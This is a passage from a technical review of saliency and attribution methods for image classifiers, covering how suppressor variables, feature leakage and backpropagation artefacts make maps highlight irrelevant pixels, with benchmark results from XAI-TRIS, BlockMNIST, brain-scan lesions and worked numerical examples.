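| Linear | 0.03; 88–90% | 0.02; 100% | 0.1; 86–94% |
| Multiplicative | 0.64; 86–100% | 0.04; 89–99% | 0.3; 91% |
| Moving shapes | 0.575; 89–100% | 0.375; 99.5–100% | 0.6; 92–100% |
| XOR | 0.1; 100% | 0.1; 100% | 0.2; 100% |

The models' accuracies are evidence of cancellation. In the linear task with correlated noise, the shape's strength is only about 8% of the noise's standard deviation. By a rough calculation, a classifier that only compared the average brightness of the two positions would be right about 53% of the time. All three models were right almost every time, so they must have removed most of the noise, presumably by using the pixels around the shapes.

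The maps got worse in most cases when correlated noise replaced white noise, and their quality varied more from image to image. The clearest drop was in importance mass accuracy in the task with moving shapes. Clark and colleagues attribute this to suppressors. In that task, however, they also lowered $\alpha$ from 0.575 to 0.375, which made the shapes fainter, so the suppressors may not be the only cause of the drop.

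*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* contains a better-controlled experiment, which holds $\alpha$ at 0.2 in a version of the XOR task and gradually replaces white noise with correlated noise. The maps deteriorated for every method except PatternLocal, which the paper introduces. Since the strength of the shapes stayed the same, the correlation in the background probably caused the deterioration.

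No method was best across all the XAI-TRIS tasks, and the quality of the maps also depended on the model. In the task with moving shapes, the convolutional network's maps were much better than the fully connected network's. This was true even with correlated noise, where both networks were almost perfectly accurate, so the difference could not be predicted from their accuracy. When the backgrounds were photographs, the fully connected network's maps tended to highlight them. LIME rarely produced a sensible map at this image size, though it did better in an earlier version of the benchmark with 8 × 8 pixel images.

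### Why edge filters score well

With correlated noise, the Laplace filter beat nearly all the attribution methods in the moving-shape and XOR tasks, although it has no access to the model. Clark and colleagues blurred the noise with a standard deviation of 10 pixels but the shapes with only 1.5, so the shapes have far sharper edges than anything in the background. If a shape's amplitude equals the standard deviation of the noise values, its edge produces a Laplace response seven or eight times the typical response to the background. White noise is full of abrupt changes, so an edge filter responds to it everywhere.

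A method can therefore score highly in these tasks by marking whatever stands out, without revealing anything about the model. Clark and colleagues advise caution about the moving-shape results because the networks could learn that task only when the shapes were strong and conspicuous. A low score is easier to interpret. Clark and colleagues tested several idealised maps with the earth mover's distance and found that an outline of the shape scored worst, below a map that marked only some of the correct pixels. Edge filters produce something like an outline, so methods that scored below them did worse than a fairly poor strategy.

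*Feature salience* tested the same concern by training convolutional networks on three versions of a set of cat and dog photographs. In the first version, 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images had a translucent watermark over part of the picture. In the second, half of the images of each animal had the watermark, and in the third, none did. All the networks then classified the same test images with and without the watermark. Pixels in the area of the watermark received, on average, about twice as much attribution as pixels across the whole image when the watermark was present, and about the same amount when it was absent.

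The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the attribution method, while whether it had predicted the label in training explained at most 3%. The watermark received less attribution in networks trained with it on half of each class than in networks trained without it. If suppression were the main cause, it would have received more.

This is good evidence that suppression explains little of the attribution in these classifiers, but the highlighted watermark was not necessarily irrelevant to the output. Adding it to half of the test images evidently disrupted networks trained without it, lowering their AUROC for distinguishing dogs from cats from 0.90 to 0.87.

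### Artificial lesions in brain scans

Medical images offer more realistic backgrounds, but nobody knows exactly which pixels of a real scan indicate the diagnosis. Researchers therefore insert artificial lesions at known positions. In *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021) put two small round lesions into half of their images and none into the rest. The background was either a slice from a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan of a brain or smooth computer-generated noise cut to the outline of a brain. Their networks averaged 94% accuracy on the scans and 98% on the noise.

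Although the lesions were identical on both backgrounds, the gradient map and one form of relevance propagation were clearer on the scans, while other methods did better on the noise. Guided Backpropagation and DeConvNet, two variants of the gradient that discard negative values during the backward pass, mostly reproduced the background. Several methods also marked lesions in images that had none, mainly on the scans. These false highlights could mislead a doctor even when the classifier's answer is correct.

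*Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification* (Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) used a harder version of the test. They took scans of 1,007 healthy adults and added three to five lesions per slice, all of them either round or irregular, which the network had to tell apart. Round lesions had a compactness above 0.8 and irregular ones below 0.4. Compactness is $4\pi A/p^2$, where $A$ is a lesion's area and $p$ its perimeter, and it equals 1 for a circle. The lesions change the brightness of the brain tissue beneath them, so the surrounding tissue is a possible suppressor because it could help a network estimate what lies underneath.

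Medical data sets are often small, so engineers commonly train a network on another task first. Oliveira and colleagues compared two such tasks for the same network, classifying ImageNet photographs and telling women's brain scans from men's. They then retrained each version on the lesions to five degrees, from only the first block of layers to the whole network. They scored each map by taking as many of its highest-ranked pixels as there were lesion pixels and measuring the share that lay in lesions.

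The networks pretrained on photographs classified the lesions more accurately, but their maps were often worse, and were worse for every attribution method when retraining covered only the first one or two blocks. More accurate networks generally had better maps, so the higher accuracy of the networks pretrained on photographs hid part of the difference. When Oliveira and colleagues compared networks with similar accuracy, the ones pretrained on brain scans had better maps for every method. They suggest that features learned for everyday objects such as cats and dogs remain in the network and disturb the maps.

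Even for accurate networks, the maps of individual images ranged from very good to very poor. How much of this comes from suppressors is unclear, because the study had no background without correlations for comparison, and leftover ImageNet features are a separate explanation for part of the results.

### Patterns inside a network

*Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt et al., 2017) extended the pattern method from linear models to deep networks. Each neuron first computes a weighted sum of its inputs, $y = w^\top x$, so this step is a small linear model with its own filter $w$ and pattern $a$.

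Most networks then pass the sum through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. The neuron only has to cancel distractors when its sum is positive, because otherwise the ReLU erases the result anyway. Kindermans and colleagues therefore estimate separate patterns for positive and negative sums. The positive one is

$$a_+ = \frac{E_+[xy] - E_+[x]\,E[y]}{w^\top E_+[xy] - w^\top E_+[x]\,E[y]}$$

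where $E_+$ averages over the inputs with a positive sum and $E$ averages over all inputs.

PatternNet and PatternAttribution use these patterns while working backward from the output, as one does when computing a gradient. PatternNet replaces each neuron's weights $w$ with $a_+$ to show the signal that the network has detected. PatternAttribution replaces them with the entry-by-entry product of $w$ and $a_+$ to show how much each part of the signal contributes to the output. In the two-feature example, the weights are (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0), so both methods assign zero to the distractor.

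To check a pattern, Kindermans and colleagues subtract the estimated signal $a y$ from the input and test whether any linear combination of the remainder still correlates with $y$. The quality of the estimate is one minus the highest such correlation. In the two-feature example, where $s$ and $d$ have variance 1, the correct pattern leaves $(d, d)$, which is uncorrelated with $s$, so the quality is 1. Using the scaled weights as the pattern gives an estimated signal of $(0.5s, -0.5s)$. This leaves $0.5s + d$ in both features, which has a correlation of 0.45 with $s$, so the quality is 0.55. The test has a weakness: an estimate that counts the entire input as signal is not penalized, because nothing remains to correlate with $y$.

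In the test on VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, the weights in the higher layers removed little more of the correlation than random directions did, while the learned patterns removed much more. This suggests that the neurons of a real network use much of their weight to cancel distractors.

A second test replaced patches of each image, each with its own average colour, starting with those a map ranked highest. The network's confidence fell fastest with the two-part patterns, and the simpler linear patterns did poorly. But this test is a form of pixel flipping, which also rewards maps for marking suppressors.

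XAI-TRIS tested this more directly. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well in the linear task, and Clark and colleagues found them the best methods in the XOR task. (That comparison excluded the convolutional network because it was difficult to train with the software version these methods require.) The two methods did worse in most other non-linear settings, particularly when the shapes' positions varied. They use fixed patterns for each neuron, estimated over the whole data set, and these tended to reproduce both shapes regardless of which one an image contained. This is no disadvantage in the XOR task, where both shapes always appear in the same places.

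Budding and colleagues found that PatternNet, like Guided Backpropagation, mostly reproduced the background of brain scans. A likely reason is that a neuron's pattern contains everything that varies with the neuron's output. For neurons in the middle of a network, this can include the brain's anatomy as well as lesions.

### PatternLocal

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* introduces PatternLocal, which applies the pattern formula once per image instead of once per neuron. Like LIME, it first fits a linear model, called a surrogate, to the network's behaviour around that image.

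PatternLocal then returns to the training data. It computes the surrogate's output $\tilde{y} = w^\top x$ for real images, gives more importance to those that resemble the image in question, and regresses each feature on that output:

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, \tilde{y})}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{y}) + \lambda}$$

The constant $\lambda$ keeps the result stable when data are scarce. The regression uses the surrogate's output because regressing on the true label would describe the task regardless of what the network had learned.

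The paper illustrates this with a variant of XOR in which a distractor $d$ contaminates both signals:

$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d$$

The label is 1 if $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same sign and −1 otherwise. A perfect classifier can compute $f = (x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$, which equals $s_1 s_2$, and use its sign. It needs $x_3$ to remove the distractor from both of the other features. The gradient of $f$ is

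$$w = (x_2 + x_3,\; x_1 - x_3,\; x_1 - x_2 - 2x_3) = (s_2,\; s_1,\; s_1 - s_2)$$

Let $s_1 = 2$, $s_2 = 0.5$ and $d = 3$. The features are then (5, −2.5, 3) and the gradient is (0.5, 2, 1.5). The suppressor $x_3$ receives 37.5% of the attribution (1.5 of 4), more than $x_1$ does.

With the gradient as the surrogate's weights, the output for any other sample is

$$\tilde{y} = 0.5(s_1 + d) + 2(s_2 - d) + 1.5d = 0.5s_1 + 2s_2$$

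The distractor cancels, so $\tilde{y}$ is uncorrelated with $x_3$. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ have variance 1, the covariances of the three features with $\tilde{y}$ are 0.5, 2 and 0. Dividing by the variance of $\tilde{y}$, which is 4.25, gives the pattern (0.12, 0.47, 0). The distractor cancels at every other point too, because $w_1 - w_2 + w_3$ is always zero. Regressing on the true label would have failed, because none of the three features is related to it on its own.

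The paper states this result for any neighbourhood defined by distance alone, but its derivation uses the covariances of the whole data set, so the zero is exact only when the neighbourhood is very wide. In this example, if $d$ also has variance 1 and the neighbourhood is defined by a Gaussian weighting with a standard deviation of 1, $x_3$ gets 17% of the attribution. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, the features within it become nearly uncorrelated and the share of $x_3$ returns to the 37.5% that it gets from the gradient. A user has to choose between describing the network near one image and reliably removing suppressors. In the paper's own simulation, the score of $x_3$ was close to zero.

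On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods in the XOR and moving-shape tasks with a fully connected network. With moving shapes on correlated noise, however, the Sobel and Laplace filters matched or beat it. The comparison also favoured methods with adjustable settings, of which PatternLocal had four and the plain gradient had none. For each data set, an automatic search tried 200 configurations and kept the one whose maps came closest to the ground-truth maps of separate validation images. This tuning isn't possible when explaining a real classifier, because no ground-truth maps are available.

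The results on the lesion images of Oliveira and colleagues depend on which scores are included. The table shows four of the nine methods, first with all scores and then with only those above 0.9 (the maximum is 1). Here the earth mover's distance (EMD) measures error, so lower is better.

| Method | EMD, all scores | Misplaced mass, all scores | EMD, above 0.9 | Misplaced mass, above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
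| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 97% | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97% | 0.196 | 98% |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 96% | 0.185 | 100% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 89% | 0.166 | 54% |

With all scores included, PatternLocal beat only LIME and did worse than both edge filters. The paper argues that comparing only the brightest regions is more realistic because people look mainly at those. In that comparison, PatternLocal had the lowest EMD of all nine methods, but integrated gradients put less of its mass outside the lesions on average. The results for integrated gradients varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 43 percentage points. PatternLocal was more consistent, and it marked an average of 2.5 super-pixels per slice, against 4.5 for LIME. However, most of the mass in PatternLocal's brightest regions fell outside the lesions, partly because super-pixels do not follow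 the lesions' outlines.

PatternLocal also needs representative training data, which a hospital may be unable to share. The images have to be aligned because the regression compares the same position across many images. In brain scans taken from a standard angle, a given position usually shows roughly the same tissue. In ordinary photographs, the pixels that show a dog's ear in one image may show a hedge or sky in others, so their covariance with the surrogate's output carries little information about the ear.

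## Gradients that mark where the object appears in other images

Feature leakage can make a gradient map highlight the wrong region even when there is no noise to cancel. For example, a dog may stand on the right in one photograph but on the left in others. Making the grass on the left of the first photograph look slightly more like a dog may still raise the "dog" logit, in which case the map marks that grass.

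### BlockMNIST and its control

BlockMNIST, a data set by Shah and colleagues, imitates this situation. Each image stacks a digit from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with a null block that contains an uninformative square pattern. Gradient maps for a fully connected network and for ResNet18, a convolutional network, marked both blocks, although blanking the null block almost never changed the networks' predictions.

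For the control, BlockMNIST-Top, Shah and colleagues put the digit at the top of every image and changed nothing else. The gradient maps then marked the digit and left the null block mostly dark. The null pattern has the same shape and brightness in both data sets, so its appearance alone can't explain why the first networks' maps marked it. The results were similar for other pairs of digits and for all ten digits. Leftovers from the random starting weights are not the cause either, because in networks trained on ordinary image collections, the gradients after training were at least ten times larger than those before training and uncorrelated with them.

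Convolutional networks trained with the digit in the top block were right only about 55% of the time when it was in the bottom block, barely better than guessing, even though they apply the same filters everywhere. Shah and colleagues explain that such networks can work out positions from the edges of the image. A network therefore has to learn separately that digits can appear in each block, and leakage can depend on where digits appeared in its training images.

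They also looked at maps from five other methods: integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, Guided Backpropagation, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) and occlusion (which covers one patch at a time and records how the output changes). On BlockMNIST, all five marked the null block as well as the digit. On BlockMNIST-Top, the methods marked only the digit, except that layer-wise relevance propagation on the ResNet18 still marked the null block.

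Occlusion uses no gradients, so its marks suggest that the logit depends somewhat on the null pattern. Shah and colleagues' conclusion that the networks rely only on the digit is therefore probably too strong.

### Five possible positions

Shah and colleagues also proved that leakage occurs in a simplified version of the data. Each input has $d$ blocks and a label $y$ of 1 or −1. One block from the first half, chosen at random, contains the signal $yu^*$, where $u^*$ is a fixed vector of length 1. The second half never contains any signal. All blocks contain weak noise of strength $\eta$.

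The network has one hidden layer of unlimited width. Earlier mathematical work showed that if training such a network converges, it reaches a max-margin classifier, which makes the lowest score for a correct label as high as possible given a fixed total size of the weights. If $\eta < 1/(10d)$, there is a max-margin classifier for which every input has

$$\|\nabla_{x_i} L\| = \begin{cases} c > 0 & \text{for } i \le d/2 \\ 0 & \text{for } i > d/2 \end{cases}$$

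where $L$ is the training loss. The gradient is equally large in every block that can hold the signal, including those that are empty in this input, and zero in every block that never holds it. The theorem shows that such a classifier exists, but not that every training run finds it. In an experiment with 10,000 hidden units, however, the trained network's gradients did follow this pattern.

That experiment used ten blocks of one number each and no noise, so an input has 1 or −1 in one of the first five positions and zeros elsewhere. Let $S = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$. Apart from a constant factor, the classifier in the theorem is then

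$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 + S) - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - S)$$

This equals $2S$ when $S$ is between −1 and 1. For the input (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), the output is 2. The output depends only on the sum of the first five numbers, so it has the same slope with respect to each of them. Four of the five are empty, so the misplaced mass is 80%.

Erasing those four positions would change nothing, because they are already zero. Their slopes describe how the output would change if a second position were also nonzero, which never happens in the data. For example, putting −1 in the first position as well would bring the output down to 0.

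### Multiplying by the input

Gradient times input solves the problem in this example. The empty positions are zero, so their products are zero and only the third position gets credit. *Null importance* (2026) reports that multiplying the gradient by the input's difference from a baseline similarly removed much of the background variation in plain gradient maps of MNIST digits. MNIST backgrounds are black, so their difference from a black baseline is zero.

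The null block in BlockMNIST contains ink, however. Suppose an input has two positions, one with the signal, 1 or −1, and the other with an uninformative mark of 0.5. The model

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 - 0.5$$

outputs exactly the label, whichever position holds the signal. For the input (1, 0.5), the gradient is (1, 1) and gradient times input is (1, 0.5), so a third of the mass lies on the mark. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the same scores. So does occlusion, because erasing the mark lowers the output from 1 to 0.5.

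This small model behaves much like the BlockMNIST networks. It is always right, and erasing the mark shifts the logit but never across zero, so the prediction stays the same. Every method still assigns some attribution to the mark.

A baseline of 0.5 in both positions would remove the false credit, because the mark would no longer differ from the baseline. For BlockMNIST, the equivalent baseline would have the null pattern in both blocks. Photographs have different backgrounds, so no single baseline works for all of them.

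Leakage can only explain highlights in places where the signal sometimes appears. If a map of the lawn photograph marks a top corner that no dog ever occupied in the training data, the cause is more likely to be a shortcut, a suppressor or a method artefact. The same applies to the marks that relevance propagation left on the null block in BlockMNIST-Top. If object outlines are available, an engineer can count how often an object covers each pixel and compare the counts with the map. This check is not conclusive, because a network that recognises dogs anywhere in an image might also respond where no training photograph showed one.

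### Removing pixels and retraining

In ordinary photographs, nobody knows exactly which pixels indicate the label. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test called remove-and-retrain (ROAR) that does not require this knowledge. An attribution method ranks the pixels of every training and test image. The tester replaces the highest-ranked pixels, a fixed share of each image, with the average colour, then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. A better ranking should make the accuracy fall further.

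Retraining takes a lot of compute, but it greatly changes the measured accuracy. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the first drop therefore came from the images' unfamiliar appearance rather than from lost information.

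They also tested the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, all sharing a strong distractor and only 4 of them informative. They removed the features in the worst possible order, uninformative ones first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, presumably because the model had used the uninformative features to cancel the distractor, but with retraining it stayed level until they began removing the informative features.

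Gradient maps, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random ranking on three large collections of photographs. Two methods that combine the gradients of noisy copies of an image, by averaging their squares or taking their variance, did much better. Plain averaging, as in SmoothGrad, did worse than a single map.

Shah and colleagues turned ROAR into a direct comparison of the highest- and lowest-ranked pixels. For a share $k$ of the pixels, they train one network on images that keep only the top $k$ and another on images that keep only the bottom $k$:

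$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k)$$

A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means the pixels with the smallest gradients are more useful for classification than those with the largest.

Gradient maps for fully connected networks scored above zero on photographs of house numbers but no better than random on pictures of clothing. Gradient maps for ResNets scored below zero on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and on ImageNet-10, a version of ImageNet with ten broad classes, whenever the images kept less than about 40% of their pixels. On CIFAR-10 with 20% of the pixels kept, the scores were about −5 percentage points for DenseNet-121, 2 for Inception-v3 and 1 for VGG-11. The scores for these three designs rose to roughly 15 after adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small, deliberately harmful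 changes to its input.

Leakage may contribute to these low scores, but it does not by itself explain negative ones. If a map marks every possible position equally, the ranking among those positions is arbitrary, so the score should be near zero. Some other effect must be moving useful pixels towards the bottom of the ranking.

The test may be part of the reason. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR, so scores can depend on how smooth a map is as well as on whether it marks the right pixels. DiffROAR uses the same procedure and could have the same problem. The shape of the removed area might also reveal the label, because the area is chosen using a network that has already classified the image. The retrained network may also use different features from the original one. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this last limitation, and they built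 BlockMNIST partly because DiffROAR alone could not settle the question.

### Why adversarial training reduces leakage

During adversarial training, an algorithm alters each training image slightly to increase the network's error as much as possible, and the network learns to classify the altered image correctly. On BlockMNIST, networks trained this way were as accurate as the others, but their gradient maps marked the digit and left the null block dark. The maps from the five other methods did the same, again except for relevance propagation on the ResNet18.

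The example with five positions suggests why. Shah and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training leads to a different classifier, which apart from a constant factor is

$$g(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \bigl[\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_i - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-3x_i - 1)\bigr]$$

On all ten possible inputs, $g$ gives the same output as $f$, either 2 or −2. But a position has no effect on $g$ until its value is above 1/3 or below −1/3. The slopes at the empty positions are therefore zero, and the slope at the position with the signal is 3.

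Suppose an attacker can change every number by up to 0.35, the limit in their experiment, and lowers all five positions of the input (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, …) by 0.35. For $f$, the sum drops from 1 to −0.75 and the output from 2 to −1.5, so the prediction is wrong. For $g$, the signal position contributes 0.95 and each of the other four subtracts 0.05, so the output is 0.75 and the prediction is right. Leaky slopes let an attacker change the output through more positions, so adversarial training penalises them.

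Shah and colleagues proved that $g$ has no leakage, but not that training produces $g$. In a network they trained, the neurons with the most influence mostly responded to a single position, and most had a threshold, as in $g$. But the exact formula can't be right for the whole range they propose, because they state the conjecture for attacks close to 0.5, and with five positions $g$ fails above 0.4. A higher threshold would fix this without bringing the leakage back.

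*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers a more general explanation. Natural images are a tiny fraction of all possible pixel combinations, and most small changes to a photograph make it less like a natural image. To tell real images apart, a network needs slopes in the directions in which they differ. Slopes in other directions don't improve its accuracy on the training data, so a penalty on all slopes should remove those first.

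Their experiments on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. As they strengthened the penalty, the networks first became less sensitive to changes that lead away from natural images, while their sensitivity to natural variation stayed about the same. With an even stronger penalty, both sensitivities and accuracy fell. The gradients looked most like real image structure at intermediate penalty strengths. In another test, they added the letter "A" to MNIST images as a distractor. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger in an adversarially trained network.

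In support of their explanation, Srinivas and colleagues argue that a linear model trained to minimise its error will give zero weight to any input that is uncorrelated with the label. This is false for the model $x_1 - x_2$, which uses a suppressor. Their explanation therefore works best for leakage, where the empty positions do not help the network cancel anything. They also acknowledge that they cannot rigorously explain why robust training has this effect.

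The measured improvement is less complete than the example maps suggest. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) measures leakage in BlockMNIST images as the length of the vector of integrated gradients scores for the null block.

| Training | Leakage | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.657 | 99.12% | 0% |
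| Adversarial, one-step attacks | 3.324 | 99.02% | 0% |
| Adversarial, repeated attacks | 2.313 | 98.97% | 28.05% |
| Penalty on the gradient of one logit | 3.461 | 94.56% | 21.14% |
| Penalty on the combined gradient of all logits | 2.259 | 93.05% | 29.36% |

The last column covers attacks that can change every pixel slightly. Adversarial training with repeated attacks reduced leakage by 37%. The penalty on one logit made the network considerably more robust but reduced leakage by only 5%, so robustness alone is not enough to prevent it. Yang and colleagues suggest that this penalty fails because it still lets the network use unreliable features for the other classes. Their own method, in the last row, penalises the slopes of all classes together but lowers accuracy by six percentage points.

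The measure does not divide the null block's scores by the total, so a network whose logits are all smaller would appear to leak less even if the map looked the same. Misplaced mass would avoid this problem.

### Training a network to ignore erased distractors

If a tester paints the sky grey in a photograph of a camel and the network's answer changes, the network may have been relying on the sky, or the grey paint itself may have caused the change. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) addresses this problem with distractor erasure tuning (DiET), which trains a copy of the network to give the same answer when distractors are removed.

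Nobody tells the method where the distractors are. It starts with a mask for each training image that keeps every pixel, and then alternates between two steps. First it shrinks the masks as far as possible without changing the copy's output much. Then it adjusts the copy so that its outputs for the masked and full images agree, while staying close to the original network's outputs. Together, the steps reduce

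$$\|m\|_1 + \lambda_1\,\|f(x) - f(x_m)\|_1 + \lambda_2\,\|f_0(x) - f(x)\|_1$$

where $m$ is the mask, $x_m$ is the image with the masked-out pixels painted a uniform colour, $f$ is the copy and $f_0$ is the original network. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance. The final masks serve as the attribution maps.

Bhalla and colleagues tested DiET on two data sets in which the relevant features were known. In one, a digit appears at a random position on a coloured background, among smaller digits and patches of noise. In the other, every chest X-ray labelled "normal" has a barely visible patch of noise at a random position. The network relied entirely on this patch. When the researchers moved the patches to the pneumonia images, its accuracy fell from 100% to 0%.

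They scored each map by taking as many of its top pixels as the ground-truth map contains and dividing the overlap of the two sets by their union, so a perfect map scores 1.

| Method | Digits | X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| DiET | 0.461 | 0.821 |
| FullGrad | 0.389 | 0.528 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.252 | 0.045 |
| Gradient | 0.117 | 0.017 |

A score of 0.461 means about 63% of the selected pixels were correct, and 0.117 means about 21%. On the X-rays, the figures are about 90% for DiET and 3% for the gradient map. The signal could appear almost anywhere in both data sets, so leakage is a plausible reason for the gradient map's poor scores, but the study did not include a fixed-position version to confirm this. FullGrad, which combines gradients from all layers of the network, did fairly well without retraining. B-cos networks, which are designed to be interpretable, also did fairly well on the digits,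 scoring 0.465, but did not train successfully on the X-rays.

The copies gave the same answers as the original networks on at least 99.5% of the images, but this does not show that a map of the copy explains the original. The classifiers $f$ and $g$ agree on every possible input in the five-position data, yet only $f$ leaks. DiET compares the copy with the original only on real images, so it could turn a network like $f$ into one like $g$ without the comparison revealing a difference. An engineer who deploys the copy gets a better network and a better map, but one who keeps using the original may get a misleadingly clean picture of it from the copy's map.

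DiET also needs training data, although 1,500 unlabelled images were enough for a version of the digit network that was only slightly worse when up to 95% of the pixels were masked. DiET does not remove suppressors, because Bhalla and colleagues define the signal as the smallest set of pixels that keeps all the information about the label, and this set includes any suppressor the network needs to recover that information.

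### Editing one layer at a time

In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) describe a newer remedy that leaves most of the network unchanged. They start with a pair of images, one with an unwanted feature and one without, and edit the network so that it responds to the first as it does to the second.

They view a layer's weights $W$ as a memory that turns an input vector $k$, the key, into an output vector $v = Wk$. The edit links the key from the corrupted image, $k^*$, to the value that the clean image produces:

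$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top$$

The matrix $C$ summarises the keys of other images and limits the effect of the edit on them. The method chooses the vector $\Lambda$ so that the new link holds.

To choose which layer to edit, the method computes integrated gradients from the corrupted image to the clean one at every layer, estimating where an edit would most reduce the difference between the two outputs. It edits that layer, checks the overall accuracy and repeats until the difference is small enough or the loss of accuracy reaches a set limit.

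On BlockMNIST, an edit using one clean image reduced leakage from 3.597 to 2.417, measured as in the 2024 study, while accuracy fell only from 99.17% to 99.03%. Editing only the final layer reduced leakage to 2.655. Retraining the last convolutional layer on 20 clean images reduced it to 2.929, with an accuracy of 98.67%. The one-image edit reduced leakage nearly as much as adversarial training with repeated attacks and took far less computation, but about two thirds of the leakage remained.

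The edit requires someone to identify the irrelevant part of the image and produce a version without it. That is easy for the null block, but much harder for a lawn that differs in every photograph. The paper also uses "feature leakage" to describe a network's reliance on an uninformative artefact. An edit that corrects this reliance may not stop the gradient from marking places where the signal lies in other images. In the model $x_1 + x_2 - 0.5$, an edit could make a mark of 0.5 count as empty, which would reduce its integrated-gradients score to zero. But the model would still have to respond when the signal appears in that position, so a plain gradient map could still mark it.

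## Errors introduced by backpropagation, pooling and integration paths

An explanation method makes a map by working backward from the network's output to the image, and each step can add highlights to the background. Some of these are artefacts of the method, while others reflect a real response of the network that hardly matters for that photograph.

### Background features that pass through a network

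A ReLU lets every positive value through, whether or not the feature behind it helps to identify the object. The backward pass then sends gradient through each ReLU that had a positive input, including those responding to irrelevant features. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) propose in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* that this is why gradient maps highlight background.

In their first test, they covered the top-left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with the same patch of 10 × 10 random pixels. A convolutional network trained on these images was about as accurate as one trained on the originals. The patch carried no information because it was identical in every image, but the gradient maps still highlighted it.

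Kim and colleagues call such maps untruthful, but the gradient correctly describes the model, though not the data, because a small change to the patch would change the logit. The patch never varied during training, so the network did not learn to ignore changes there. A convolutional network also applies the same filters to the corner that it needs for objects elsewhere.

Their second test compared background and object features inside a network. They outlined the objects in 100 correctly classified images, ten per class, and occluded activations at either background or object positions, adding a few positions at a time in random order. After each step, they measured how far the correct class's logit exceeded the next highest. Averaged over 50 random orders, this gap shrank much more when they occluded object features than when they occluded background features.

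Even so, the network seemed to keep background features about as often as object features. Kim and colleagues judged this by looking at pictures of the activations and left counting them to later work. The evidence that background features matter less is therefore stronger than the evidence that networks fail to filter them out.

They also followed the gradient backward through Inception V4, a larger network. In the late layers the background's gradient was fairly small, but it grew towards the input, which they attribute to repeated multiplication. Their remedy, Rectified Gradient or RectGrad, therefore filters at every layer instead of cleaning up the finished map:

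$$R_i^{(l)} = \begin{cases} R_i^{(l+1)} & \text{if } a_i^{(l)} R_i^{(l+1)} > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $a_i^{(l)}$ is the activation of unit $i$ in layer $l$, and $R_i^{(l+1)}$ is the gradient that reaches it from the layer above. Their product estimates how much the unit contributes to the output. The threshold $\tau$ is a percentile of these products, usually the 98th, so only about 2% of the units pass their gradient back. At the input, the method multiplies the result by the pixel values and discards negative scores.

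Suppose four units have activations of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and gradients of 1, 10, −100 and 1,000. The products are 3, 20, −100 and 0. If only one unit may pass, RectGrad selects the second. Choosing by activation would select the first, and choosing by gradient would select the fourth, which is inactive.

RectGrad gave the random patch very little attribution, and in the 100 outlined images it put less on the background than the other methods. Kim and colleagues also removed the lowest-ranked pixels and retrained the network. On their measure of lost accuracy, where lower is better, RectGrad scored 0.338 and a random ranking scored 0.444. When they removed the highest-ranked pixels instead, RectGrad barely beat gradient times input, at 0.539 against 0.541.

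How much background appears depends on the threshold. In photographs of cabbage butterflies, thresholds between the 80th and 90th percentiles left flowers and grass in the map, while those above the 95th left mainly the spots on the wings. Kim and colleagues suggest that the flowers and grass may help the network recognise the butterfly. If so, the higher thresholds hide a real influence, and a dark background at the 98th percentile is not evidence that the network ignored it.

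### What altered backward passes recover

With a threshold of zero, RectGrad is the same as Guided Backpropagation multiplied by the input, with negative scores removed. Both methods can break the rule that an input that doesn't affect the output should get a score of zero. Suppose two hidden units each copy the brightness of a grass pixel, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The output is always zero, and so is the gradient, because the slopes 1 and −1 cancel. Guided Backpropagation discards the −1 and gives the pixel a score of 1.

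Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that in a network with one convolutional layer, random weights and enough filters, the Guided Backpropagation map is approximately the input image, whichever class it is supposed to explain.

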